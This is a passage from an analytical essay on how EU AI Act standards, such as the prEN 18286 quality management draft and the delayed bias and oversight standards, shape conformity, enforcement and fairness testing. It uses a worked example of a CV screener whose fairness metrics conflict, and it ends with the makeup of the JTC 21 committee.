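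The details below come from the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which is free to read. The standards bodies sell the final text, and some details may have changed. One public difference is that the draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, whereas the approved version is "primarily intended" for providers of high-risk systems. Some of the numbering probably changed too. In July 2026, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), three specialists at the British certification company BSI, referred in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* to subclauses such as 8.9 and 9.7, which the draft doesn't have.

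Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope and definitions. The duties are in the other seven:

| Clause | Subject | Example of a duty on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Quality management system | Record how it meets each essential requirement |
| 5 | Management responsibility | Make a specific role accountable for approving risk controls |
| 6 | Planning | Set quality objectives that someone can verify |
| 7 | Support | Make sure that staff are competent |
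| 8 | Product realisation | Turn legal requirements into concrete ones for each system |
| 9 | Operation and control | Monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents |
| 10 | Performance evaluation | Review the procedures if an incident shows they were inadequate |

The draft defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This is unusual, because ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, includes what customers expect in its definition of quality. An employer might like a tool that filters out everyone over 50, but under the draft's definition the tool would be of poor quality because EU law restricts age discrimination in hiring. Naderi and colleagues attribute essentially the same definition to EN 18286.

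This includes the applicant in the definition of a good product, but only as far as the law protects them. The same problem arises for systems outside the high-risk class, which face few requirements. Naderi and colleagues estimate that providers of such systems could have about 47% of the clauses assessed as they stand and another 37% after reinterpretation. They warn that certified "quality" would then come close to "an empty statement".

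Annex A of the draft describes how providers should consult people about fundamental rights. They should identify whom the system might harm, especially disadvantaged groups, set clear aims, give people meaningful information, and report back on the outcome. Consultation should start before design work does. If providers can't reach the people affected, they should consider alternatives such as human rights organisations. The results may lead a provider to change what the system is for. For example, a recruitment firm might learn from disabled applicants that its video test penalises people with a speech impairment.

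This part of the draft is closest to UNESCO's principle that many stakeholders should take part in governing AI. However, Annex A is *informative*, which in a standard means that it explains or advises but creates no requirement. A provider could ignore it and still conform.

According to the table in Annex ZA, the draft was meant to cover all thirteen points of Article 17(1), the duty in Article 72 to monitor systems after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. The point on risk management is covered only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The table omits Article 14, on human oversight, so a provider could follow every clause and gain no presumption that its human oversight is adequate. The table also doesn't link the draft's subclause on environmental sustainability to any article of the Act.

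It is unclear how far the presumption applies even to Article 17. In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described the presumption under Article 40 as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. A national authority would probably still hesitate to fault a provider for following a standard that the Commission had listed for this purpose. But CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything". The standard gives a company procedures for working towards compliance, but most of the tests a product must pass will be in standards that don't exist yet.

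### The missing standards

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed both that deadline and the extension to August that the Commission granted in June. In October 2025 they agreed on emergency measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. The target was the last quarter of 2026.

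Skipping the second vote saves time but weakens the enquiry. Comments from national bodies and the public would normally shape the final text before that vote. Under the emergency procedure, JTC 21 addresses them in the next version, after the first is published. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

By 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard to have been published. CEN-CENELEC sent its drafts on risk management, *prEN 18228* (2026), and logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), to enquiry in May. It has also released a new cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), this year. The table adds the other main drafts that Luxembourg's standards authorities listed in July in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

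| Draft | Subject | Article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German comment period closed 7 October 2026 |
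| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft issued in 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

Standards for accuracy and robustness, the other requirements in Article 15, are harder to trace. In October 2025 prEN 18229-2 covered them, but that number is now used for transparency. The July list of major standards has no general replacement, though it does include drafts on evaluating computer vision and language-processing systems.

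The Official Journal published the reference to EN 18286 almost nine months after the standard's enquiry ended. At the same pace, the reference to an oversight standard based on prEN 18229-3 would be published around the end of June 2027, five months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to hiring. This is a rough estimate, because skipping the formal vote could shorten the process and a negative enquiry would lengthen it.

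Even a complete set of standards won't settle how much harm is too much. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Greek standards body. The legislature left that decision to a standards committee, and the committee leaves it to each company. Two hiring firms could therefore follow the same standard, tolerate different rates of wrongful rejection and both conform.

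### Did the delay fix anything?

The European Union justified the postponement by saying that delays in standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable argument about cost, since a provider without a standard has to invent its own tests and may have to pay for new ones when the standard arrives. But it fits poorly with the EU's own template for product laws, under which authorities should be able to enforce essential requirements without a standard. If providers really can't comply with Article 14 until a standards committee has explained it, the article is probably too vague.

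In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. She considers the Act over-regulation and its demands on high-risk systems excessive, so in her view a later date leaves the main fault in place. Someone who thinks the requirements are about right could accept her description of the Omnibus without sharing her complaint, since the standards bodies needed more time. Her criticism will be stronger if December 2027 approaches and the standards are still missing. Another postponement would then be hard to defend as a technical adjustment.

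### What a provider can do without a standard

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists four ways to show that a system meets an essential requirement. A provider may use:

1. harmonised standards with a reference in the Official Journal
2. common specifications
3. other standards
4. other technical solutions, including its own

A provider that chooses the third or fourth must justify its measures in the technical documentation and supply objective evidence that they satisfy the requirement. To test human oversight, the recruitment firm could hide 50 wrongly rejected CVs among 500 and count how many its test recruiters find. If they find 40, the firm has evidence, but it still has to argue that 80% is enough, because Article 14 sets no pass mark.

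Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to human oversight for use until the standards are ready. A provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity, but could at least show an authority that its choices weren't arbitrary.

*Common specifications* are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. Article 41 allows this if the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. It also requires that the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard and that the Commission does not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period. Common specifications bring the same presumption as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

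For human oversight, the two missed deadlines satisfy the first condition. The second is doubtful while prEN 18229-3 is moving through the committee. The power is therefore mainly a fallback in case the standards are delayed again in 2027. Using it would let officials who answer to elected institutions choose the test, though they would still need much of the technical expertise that is now in JTC 21.

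### Who checks the system before it is sold

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment:

- **Most uses in Annex III**, including hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. The provider assesses itself, whether or not a harmonised standard exists.
- **Biometric systems.** The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.
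- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices. The provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body.

Naderi and colleagues, whose employer sells third-party assessments, state in a slide that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need one. That is wrong for the recruitment firm. But the lack of standards does make outside assessment more common. Until the standards exist, every provider of a high-risk facial recognition system will need a notified body to assess it. Product makers may get some relief from the Omnibus, which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection.

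In a self-assessment, the firm checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15. The documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. The firm also confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

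Self-assessment is cheap, and the EU relies on it for many ordinary products, but it gives the firm a commercial interest in passing its own test. This conflict of interest matters more for human oversight than for a requirement such as electrical safety, where a second laboratory can repeat the measurement and compare the result with a fixed limit. When the firm chooses both the test and the pass mark, even a sincere self-assessment can be far too lenient.

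### Market surveillance and fines

National *market surveillance authorities* check products after they go on sale. They can demand a provider's documentation and, if other checks don't suffice, its source code. Employers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, so rejected applicants are more likely to know that there is something to complain to these authorities about.

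The authority then has to find out who was at fault. If the hiring tool gave recruiters no way to reverse a rejection, the provider failed to meet Article 14. The fault may instead lie with the employer, which is the deployer. According to the German technical association VDE's summary of Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures and suspend the system if risks appear. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that leaves one untrained assistant to review 2,000 rejections a day has probably broken that duty, however good the interface is.

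If the system doesn't comply, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. It can also fine the provider under Article 99 or, in some countries, ask a court to do so. Article 14 isn't on the list of provisions that lead to fines, but the list does include Article 16, which obliges providers to make sure their systems meet the essential requirements. Small firms face the lower of two limits on fines, so one with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most 3% of that, or €1.2 million.

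Following a harmonised standard protects a provider against much of this, but it doesn't guarantee that the product can stay on sale. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a compliant system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it can still require the provider to remove the risk. If recruiters using a compliant tool kept approving discriminatory rejections, the authority could order the provider to change the tool.

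## What does fairness become in a hiring system?

Before an authority can order the recruitment firm to stop discriminatory rejections, it has to establish that they are discriminatory. The voluntary texts are little help. The OECD lists fairness among the values that AI actors should respect, alongside non-discrimination, equality and social justice, but doesn't define it. UNESCO's Recommendation goes slightly further by calling for AI actors to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing or perpetuating discriminatory outcomes, and for people to have an effective remedy against biased decisions by algorithms. If the firm's tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, an authority couldn't determine from either text whether the firm has fallen short.

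### What the Act requires of hiring tools

Under Annex III of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for recruitment or selection, for example to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. The firm's system is unlikely to qualify, because scoring applicants' suitability from their personal data is almost certainly profiling.

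Most of the Act's rules on bias are in Article 10. From December 2027, providers of hiring tools must:

- examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors
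- make sure the data have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used

These duties mainly concern the data that go into a system, and good data don't guarantee fair results. The firm could train its tool on equal numbers of CVs from men and women, and the tool could still reject more women than men, perhaps because it learned to score uninterrupted careers higher.

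Other parts of the Act deal more directly with the system's results. Under Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must, when appropriate, include the system's performance for specific groups. The firm therefore has to choose how to measure discrimination and record what it finds. But the Act doesn't specify a metric or limit how much results can differ between groups. The firm has to turn to EU discrimination law for that, which already applies to employers.

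### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The firm can't compare how its tool treats ethnic groups unless it knows applicants' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats ethnicity as "special category" data, along with health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership, and prohibits its use without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are outside this category, so the firm can compare applicants by either one under the ordinary data protection rules.

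The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal ground for using special-category data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The use must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
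3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
6. The provider records why it needed the data.

The Omnibus also extended this permission to employers and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The European Union reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise outside the high-risk class, such as in tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a already applies, so the firm can begin testing before the high-risk rules take effect.

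The recruitment firm will have to look for bias, because Article 10 requires this of providers of high-risk systems. An employer that uses its tool has permission under Article 4a but no duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. That is true of the extension, but readers could apply it too broadly, because the sentence in Article 4a that rules out an obligation doesn't cover providers of high-risk systems.

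The EU's two data protection bodies wanted a narrower permission. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they asked the legislators to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope clearly, according to the National Law Review. According to Mondaq, they also wanted to allow the practice only where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The legislators kept the strict necessity test but did not adopt that phrase.

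The fourth condition is hard to apply to hiring, because applications usually go to the employer and not to the software firm. If the employer asks applicants about their ethnicity, sending the answers to the firm or an outside auditor for testing could breach the ban on sharing. The firm might argue that it isn't "another party" because it only processes the data on the employer's behalf, but Article 4a doesn't settle this. The employer could also run the test itself, although it may lack the expertise and has less reason to, since Article 4a doesn't require it to.

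### The draft standard on bias

One of the European standards that should supply tests for the Act, prEN 18283, covers bias. DIN describes its subject as "concepts, measures and requirements for assessment and treatment of bias". It includes both bias in data and bias from the algorithm's design, so it may fill some of the gap that Article 10 leaves.

The standard's scope may leave out bias that results from what an employer asked for. According to DIN, the standard includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", a phrase that doesn't mention applicants. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, similarly describes the subject as bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. If an employer specifies that it wants candidates without career breaks, a tool that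 follows the specification will put many mothers at a disadvantage. EU law can treat this as indirect discrimination whatever the employer intended. The scope also refers to "the context of the AI Act", which may bring such cases back in, and the detailed requirements could be stricter than the description.

The standard is unlikely to be ready much before it is needed. Experts reviewed it in January 2026, together with a companion draft on dataset quality. They aimed to submit both to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, according to ETUC. DIN dates its edition of the bias draft November 2026. If the enquiry lasts about three months and the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, the standard's reference would be published in the Official Journal around November 2027, just before the hiring rules apply. The bias standard may well take longer. Even EN 18286,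 which covers the less contentious subject of quality management, failed to win enough support from national bodies at its enquiry and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC.

CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias in AI, describes several fairness metrics. The standards bodies have also adopted a specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, but *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, points out that it isn't a standard. Neither document gives the firm a presumption of conformity, so it has to choose its own metrics, which can give conflicting results.

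### A CV screener that passes one test and fails two

In an invented example, a firm tests its CV screener on 1,000 past applications after experienced recruiters have judged which applicants were qualified for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 240 | 160 |
| Selected by the screener | 180 | 84 |
| Selected and qualified | 156 | 72 |

The recruiters judged 40% of the men and 40% of the women to be qualified. These counts give four common measures of fairness. The last column shows what the measures would be if the firm changed the screener to select 36 more women, 24 of them qualified.

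| Fairness metric | What must be equal | Men | Women | Women, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: share of all applicants selected | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Equality of opportunity | True positive rate: share of qualified applicants selected | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Predictive parity | Precision: share of selected applicants who are qualified | 87% | 86% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate: share of unqualified applicants selected | 7% | 5% | 10% |

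A fifth metric, *equalised odds*, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal.

Before the change, the firm can truthfully advertise that a selected woman is about as likely to be qualified as a selected man. An employer that interviews only the shortlist would see nothing wrong. But the screener picks women at 0.70 times the rate of men, and a qualified woman has a 45% chance of selection against 65% for a qualified man. The rejected women have a serious complaint that precision doesn't reflect, because precision is calculated only from the people selected.

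Chance could explain part of the 9-point gap in selection rates. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 600 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 400) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 4 to 14 points. Since it excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about −8 to 26 points, and the firm could not rule out chance. A small employer may therefore never have enough applicants to detect a real problem, especially if it affects a small ethnic minority or a group such as disabled women.

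### Selecting more women

Selecting 36 more women closes the gap in selection rates and narrows the gap in true positive rates. The 24 qualified women among them gain a chance at a job they had wrongly been denied. However, one in five selected women is now unqualified, compared with about one in seven or eight selected men. Recruiters who notice this may trust applications from women less. An unqualified woman also has a better chance of selection than an unqualified man.

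Whether the change is lawful depends on how the firm makes it. A lower pass mark for women would treat applicants differently because of their sex, which is risky even when the purpose is to correct an imbalance. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave sufficiently qualified women preference over better-qualified men for university posts. If the firm found that the screener penalised career breaks, removing that criterion for everyone would be legally safer.

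A screener that recognises qualified women as well as it recognises qualified men would be better still. If it selected 120 women, 104 of them qualified, all four metrics would match those for men. This is mathematically possible because the two groups contain the same share of qualified people, so the firm only needs a better tool.

### When no tool can pass every test

If the groups differ in how many applicants are qualified, even a better tool can't equalise everything. The reason is an identity that holds for any group that includes at least one unqualified applicant and from which the screener selects at least one qualified applicant:

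FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that is qualified. FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision.

The identity comes from counting people. In a group of N applicants, the screener selects TPR × p × N who are qualified and FPR × (1 − p) × N who are not. Dividing the second count by the first gives the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected, which also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the formula. For the women in the original test, FPR is 0.4/0.6 × 12/72 × 0.45 = 0.05, which matches the 5% in the table.

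Now suppose that only 120 of the 400 women are qualified, a base rate of 30%, while the men's base rate stays at 40%. The firm builds a screener with the same true positive rate and the same precision for both sexes. It selects 90 women, of whom 78 are qualified. The false positive rate for women is 12/280, or 4.3%, against 6.7% for men. FPR has to differ because p differs while the last two factors are the same.

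Selection rates differ too, since each equals p × TPR/PPV. The screener selects 22.5% of the women and 30% of the men. To equalise these rates, the firm would have to select 30 more women. If all of them were qualified, the women's true positive rate would rise to 90%, far above the men's. If none were, the women's precision would fall to 65%. Any mixture would also leave the true positive rates, the precision, or both unequal between women and men.

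A perfect screener would select every qualified applicant and nobody else, so its true positive rate, false positive rate and precision would be the same for men and women. It would still select 40% of men and 30% of women, because those are the shares who are qualified.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 in a study of software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It also applies to hiring, where it makes the choice of metric a moral decision. Someone who believes that fewer women are qualified because employers denied them training may want equal selection rates, while someone who thinks a new employer shouldn't have to make up for that may prefer equal chances for equally qualified applicants.

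The calculations also assume that the recruiters were right about who was qualified. If they had overlooked 40 qualified women, all of whom the screener rejected, the women's true positive rate would be 72/200, or 36%, instead of 45%. Metrics that treat past judgements as correct can therefore hide the bias in those judgements. For this reason, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) recommends "bias transforming" metrics, which don't take existing inequalities as the correct baseline. Demographic parity is an example, but it ignores qualifications, so the firm could satisfy it by choosing women at random.

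### The four-fifths rule and EU law

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted guidelines that include a numerical rule of thumb for selection rates. The agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The CV screener fails this test because the selection rate for women, 21%, is only 0.70 of the highest rate, 30%. Selecting 12 more women would raise their rate to 24% and the ratio to exactly 0.80. New York City's law on hiring audits uses the same kind of ratio but sets no pass mark.

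The four-fifths rule doesn't decide a case by itself. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and an employer can defend a criterion that the job requires. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, although rejected applicants can still sue.

Under EU law, a practice is *indirect discrimination* if it appears neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can't justify it. The claimant must first present evidence of the disadvantage. The employer must then rebut that evidence or show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The law sets no numerical threshold for the disadvantage. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) found that courts seldom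 set a percentage and more often use phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men.

The few figures in the case law are hard to apply to hiring. In one case, the Court of Justice found discrimination where women made up 80% of the people affected, and in two cases about part-time workers, the shares were 87% and 87.9%. Women make up 43% of the applicants the CV screener rejected (316 of 736), but that share could not have come close to 80% because women are only 40% of all applicants. Women's share of the people affected can be a workable measure for part-time workers, most of whom are women, but it can miss a large disparity in a more mixed group.

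Courts can disagree about the same percentages. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, two women challenged a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. In 1999, the Court of Justice suggested that this 8.5-point gap did not, on the face of it, show a considerable difference, but left the decision to the British courts. A year later, a majority in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the disparity large enough, mainly because it had persisted for years. The government still won because the judges accepted its justification for the rule. The CV screener's gap is about the same in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates is much lower (0.70 against 0.89), and a lawyer could argue for either measure.

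### Can fairness be automated?

Wachter and colleagues conclude that software can't determine by itself whether a system is fair under EU law. A court has to decide which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with and how much harm is too much. It decides case by case, in light of local history and society. The researchers call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it a deliberate and valuable feature of the law.

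Courts can differ in which groups they compare when deciding whether a requirement discriminates. A German foundation offered a scholarship only to people who had passed the German state law examination, and an applicant who had studied abroad argued that this was ethnic discrimination. The Court of Justice disagreed because nothing showed that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than others. A Swedish labour court took a broader view when a job required Swedish, accepting that the requirement could put anyone who wasn't Swedish at a disadvantage, though it found the requirement justified. A hiring tool could apply requirements like these to thousands of applicants without anyone making either comparison.

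Wachter and colleagues also worry that firms gain power when they choose the test. A developer can pick whichever metric makes its product look best and build it into the code, which takes a decision away from judges. Applicants are less likely to notice discrimination by software than a job advertisement that excludes immigrants, because software can mark them down for an unexpected pattern in their CVs.

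The three researchers do propose a standard statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*, as evidence for a judge to interpret. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of selected ones, first overall and then among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. In the CV screener's test, women are 43% of those rejected and 32% of those selected. Among qualified applicants, they are 51% of those rejected (88 of 172) and still 32% of those selected (72 of 228), so a lack of qualifications doesn't explain the gap. Amazon has since added the statistic to its bias-detection software.

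The weak point of this proposal is the phrase "alike in some relevant way". If the firm compared only applicants with uninterrupted careers, the gap might disappear, but the dispute may be about whether a career break is a fair reason to reject someone. Wachter and colleagues would leave that question to judges, so the statistic can make the evidence more consistent but does not determine the verdict.

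A more practical objection is that the firm has to set the screener's pass mark before launch, while a court ruling may come years after the tool has rejected its first applicants. If the law gives no number, the firm will choose one anyway, perhaps without realising it. Kaplow's distinction suggests a compromise in which a European standard could set a threshold that triggers an investigation, much as the four-fifths rule does, and leave courts to decide whether the difference is justified. A firm might then aim just above the threshold and stop looking for disparities, but at present it can set its own threshold and needn't disclose it outside the company unless an authority asks for the documentation.

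Supporters of algorithms add that human recruiters are also hard to check. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that software can make discrimination easier to prove if the law requires firms to keep the records and open them to examination. A firm can rerun its screener on the same 1,000 CVs in minutes with every career break removed, whereas a recruiter could not judge them again without remembering the first attempt. If the gap between men and women narrows, a court will know that the employer has to justify its use of career breaks.

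## Who makes the value judgements that standards contain?

Until a court decides whether an employer can justify using career breaks, the hiring tool reflects someone else's view of how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. The AI Act leaves many such judgements open, and standards committees must settle them or leave them to others. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the "real rule-making" would happen in standardisation.

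### How much risk is acceptable?

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate and judge whether the *residual risk*, the part that remains, is "acceptable". The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The recruitment firm can estimate a probability by testing its tool, and might find that it wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. The firm can't determine by testing whether 2% is acceptable, because that depends on how much a lost job matters compared with the time the tool saves.

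Product standards have always contained value judgements. A limit on lead in toy paint reflects a view of how much harm to children is tolerable. But chemists can measure the lead, and toxicologists broadly agree on what it does. Discrimination and loss of privacy have no comparable unit of measurement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, lists these non-physical harms among the reasons precise AI standards are hard to write.

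Committees often prescribe a procedure instead of a result. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that this tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. The draft standard on risk management, for example, lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. This seems to conflict with the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, under which a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and its tests should be reproducible.

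### Whose losses count?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which raises a similar problem. Suppose the firm's tool estimates the probability p that an applicant is qualified. Interviewing an unqualified person costs the employer €200, and missing a qualified one costs it €300. The expected cost of an interview is then (1 − p) × €200, and the expected cost of a rejection is p × €300. The interview is cheaper when

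p > 200 / (200 + 300) = 0.40.

This counts only the employer's money. If a qualified applicant who misses the interview loses €700, the total cost of a wrongful rejection rises to €1,000 and the cut-off falls to

p > 200 / (200 + 1,000) ≈ 0.17.

An applicant with a 30% chance of being qualified gets an interview under the second calculation but not under the first, although the software makes the same prediction in both. A committee that defined appropriate accuracy by the employer's costs would be taking the employer's side, even if its members considered the choice technical.

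The Commission made one such judgement when it decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives as one reason that the ISO standard treats risk as a risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On the ISO definition alone, wrongly rejecting a qualified woman might matter only if she sued or the press found out. Officials decided that the interests that counted were those of the people affected.

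### Can rights be treated as risks?

Critics of the Act's approach object to treating a right as a quantity of harm to keep low. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", meaning that they normally defeat arguments about what would benefit society overall. A risk calculation can obscure this because it adds up harms across people. If 20 of 10,000 qualified applicants have a speech impairment and an automated video test rejects all of them, the overall rate of wrongful rejection rises by only about 0.2 percentage points, which a manager could easily call acceptable. Yet each of the 20 has lost any chance of the job because of a disability, and the time the test saves recruiters does not compensate these applicants.

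The usual reply is that European law already weighs most rights against other interests. Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights if the law provides for them, they respect the essence of the right, and they are necessary and proportionate. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Even indirect discrimination is lawful if the employer can justify it. A standard also could not demand zero risk of wrongful rejection, since no hiring tool or human recruiter would meet it. The Act also excludes some practices from this weighing by prohibiting them.

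The reply answers anyone who thinks that rights may never be weighed, but it is less convincing as a defence of leaving the weighing to a company. A judge hears from the person affected, has no financial stake in the outcome and publishes reasons for a decision that a higher court can overturn. The company decides in private, before anyone has complained, and loses sales if it decides against its own product.

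The method is closer to proportionality than the critics suggest. Because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, the firm can't just weigh the 20 applicants against the recruiters' time. It first has to ask whether a written alternative to the video test would remove the problem, much as a court asks whether a less intrusive measure would do. The stronger part of the critics' objection is about who does the weighing. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

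### Disclosure instead of an answer

The Oxford researchers Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt set out three ways the standards bodies could handle such questions. One is to answer them, for instance by deciding how large a gap in selection rates is unfair. That would give providers a clear test, but the public never chose these committees to make moral decisions. Another is to write down whatever consensus already exists. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense of safety, because a consensus can be wrong, and that where there is none, developers or users would have to decide. The draft on risk management seems to be heading that way.

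Their own proposal is "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the system's use would make the moral choice. The recruitment firm might have to publish its tool's selection rates and true positive rates for men and women, along with the number of CVs it tested. An employer, perhaps together with its staff representatives, could then compare several tools and reject one that missed too many qualified women.

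This has a practical advantage, because a committee can agree on what a firm must report without agreeing on what fairness is. It would also help journalists and unions, who have no general right to see the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities. But the employer is not neutral, and staff representatives speak for people who already have jobs there. Rejected applicants would still have no say, even if they could read the figures. A committee would also have to decide which groups and errors belong in the report, so it would still make some of the moral choices.

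The proposal may also need a change in the law. *It's complicated*, a study of fairness under the Act, notes that committees have considerable discretion but must stay within legal limits. For example, if the Act required providers to test only their input data for discrimination, a standard might not be able to extend that duty to a system's output (*It's complicated*, 2025). Since the Act mostly requires providers to give documentation to authorities and deployers, a standard that made them publish their results might exceed those limits.

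### Who sits in JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts who draft the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. It found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
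| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four each, and Amazon had two. The count leaves out anyone who doesn't advertise their role online, so it may overstate the share of consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise theirs.

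The official figures don't establish whether industry has a majority. In January 2025, the European Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts and acknowledged that most were still from industry. A year later, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or who counted as independent.

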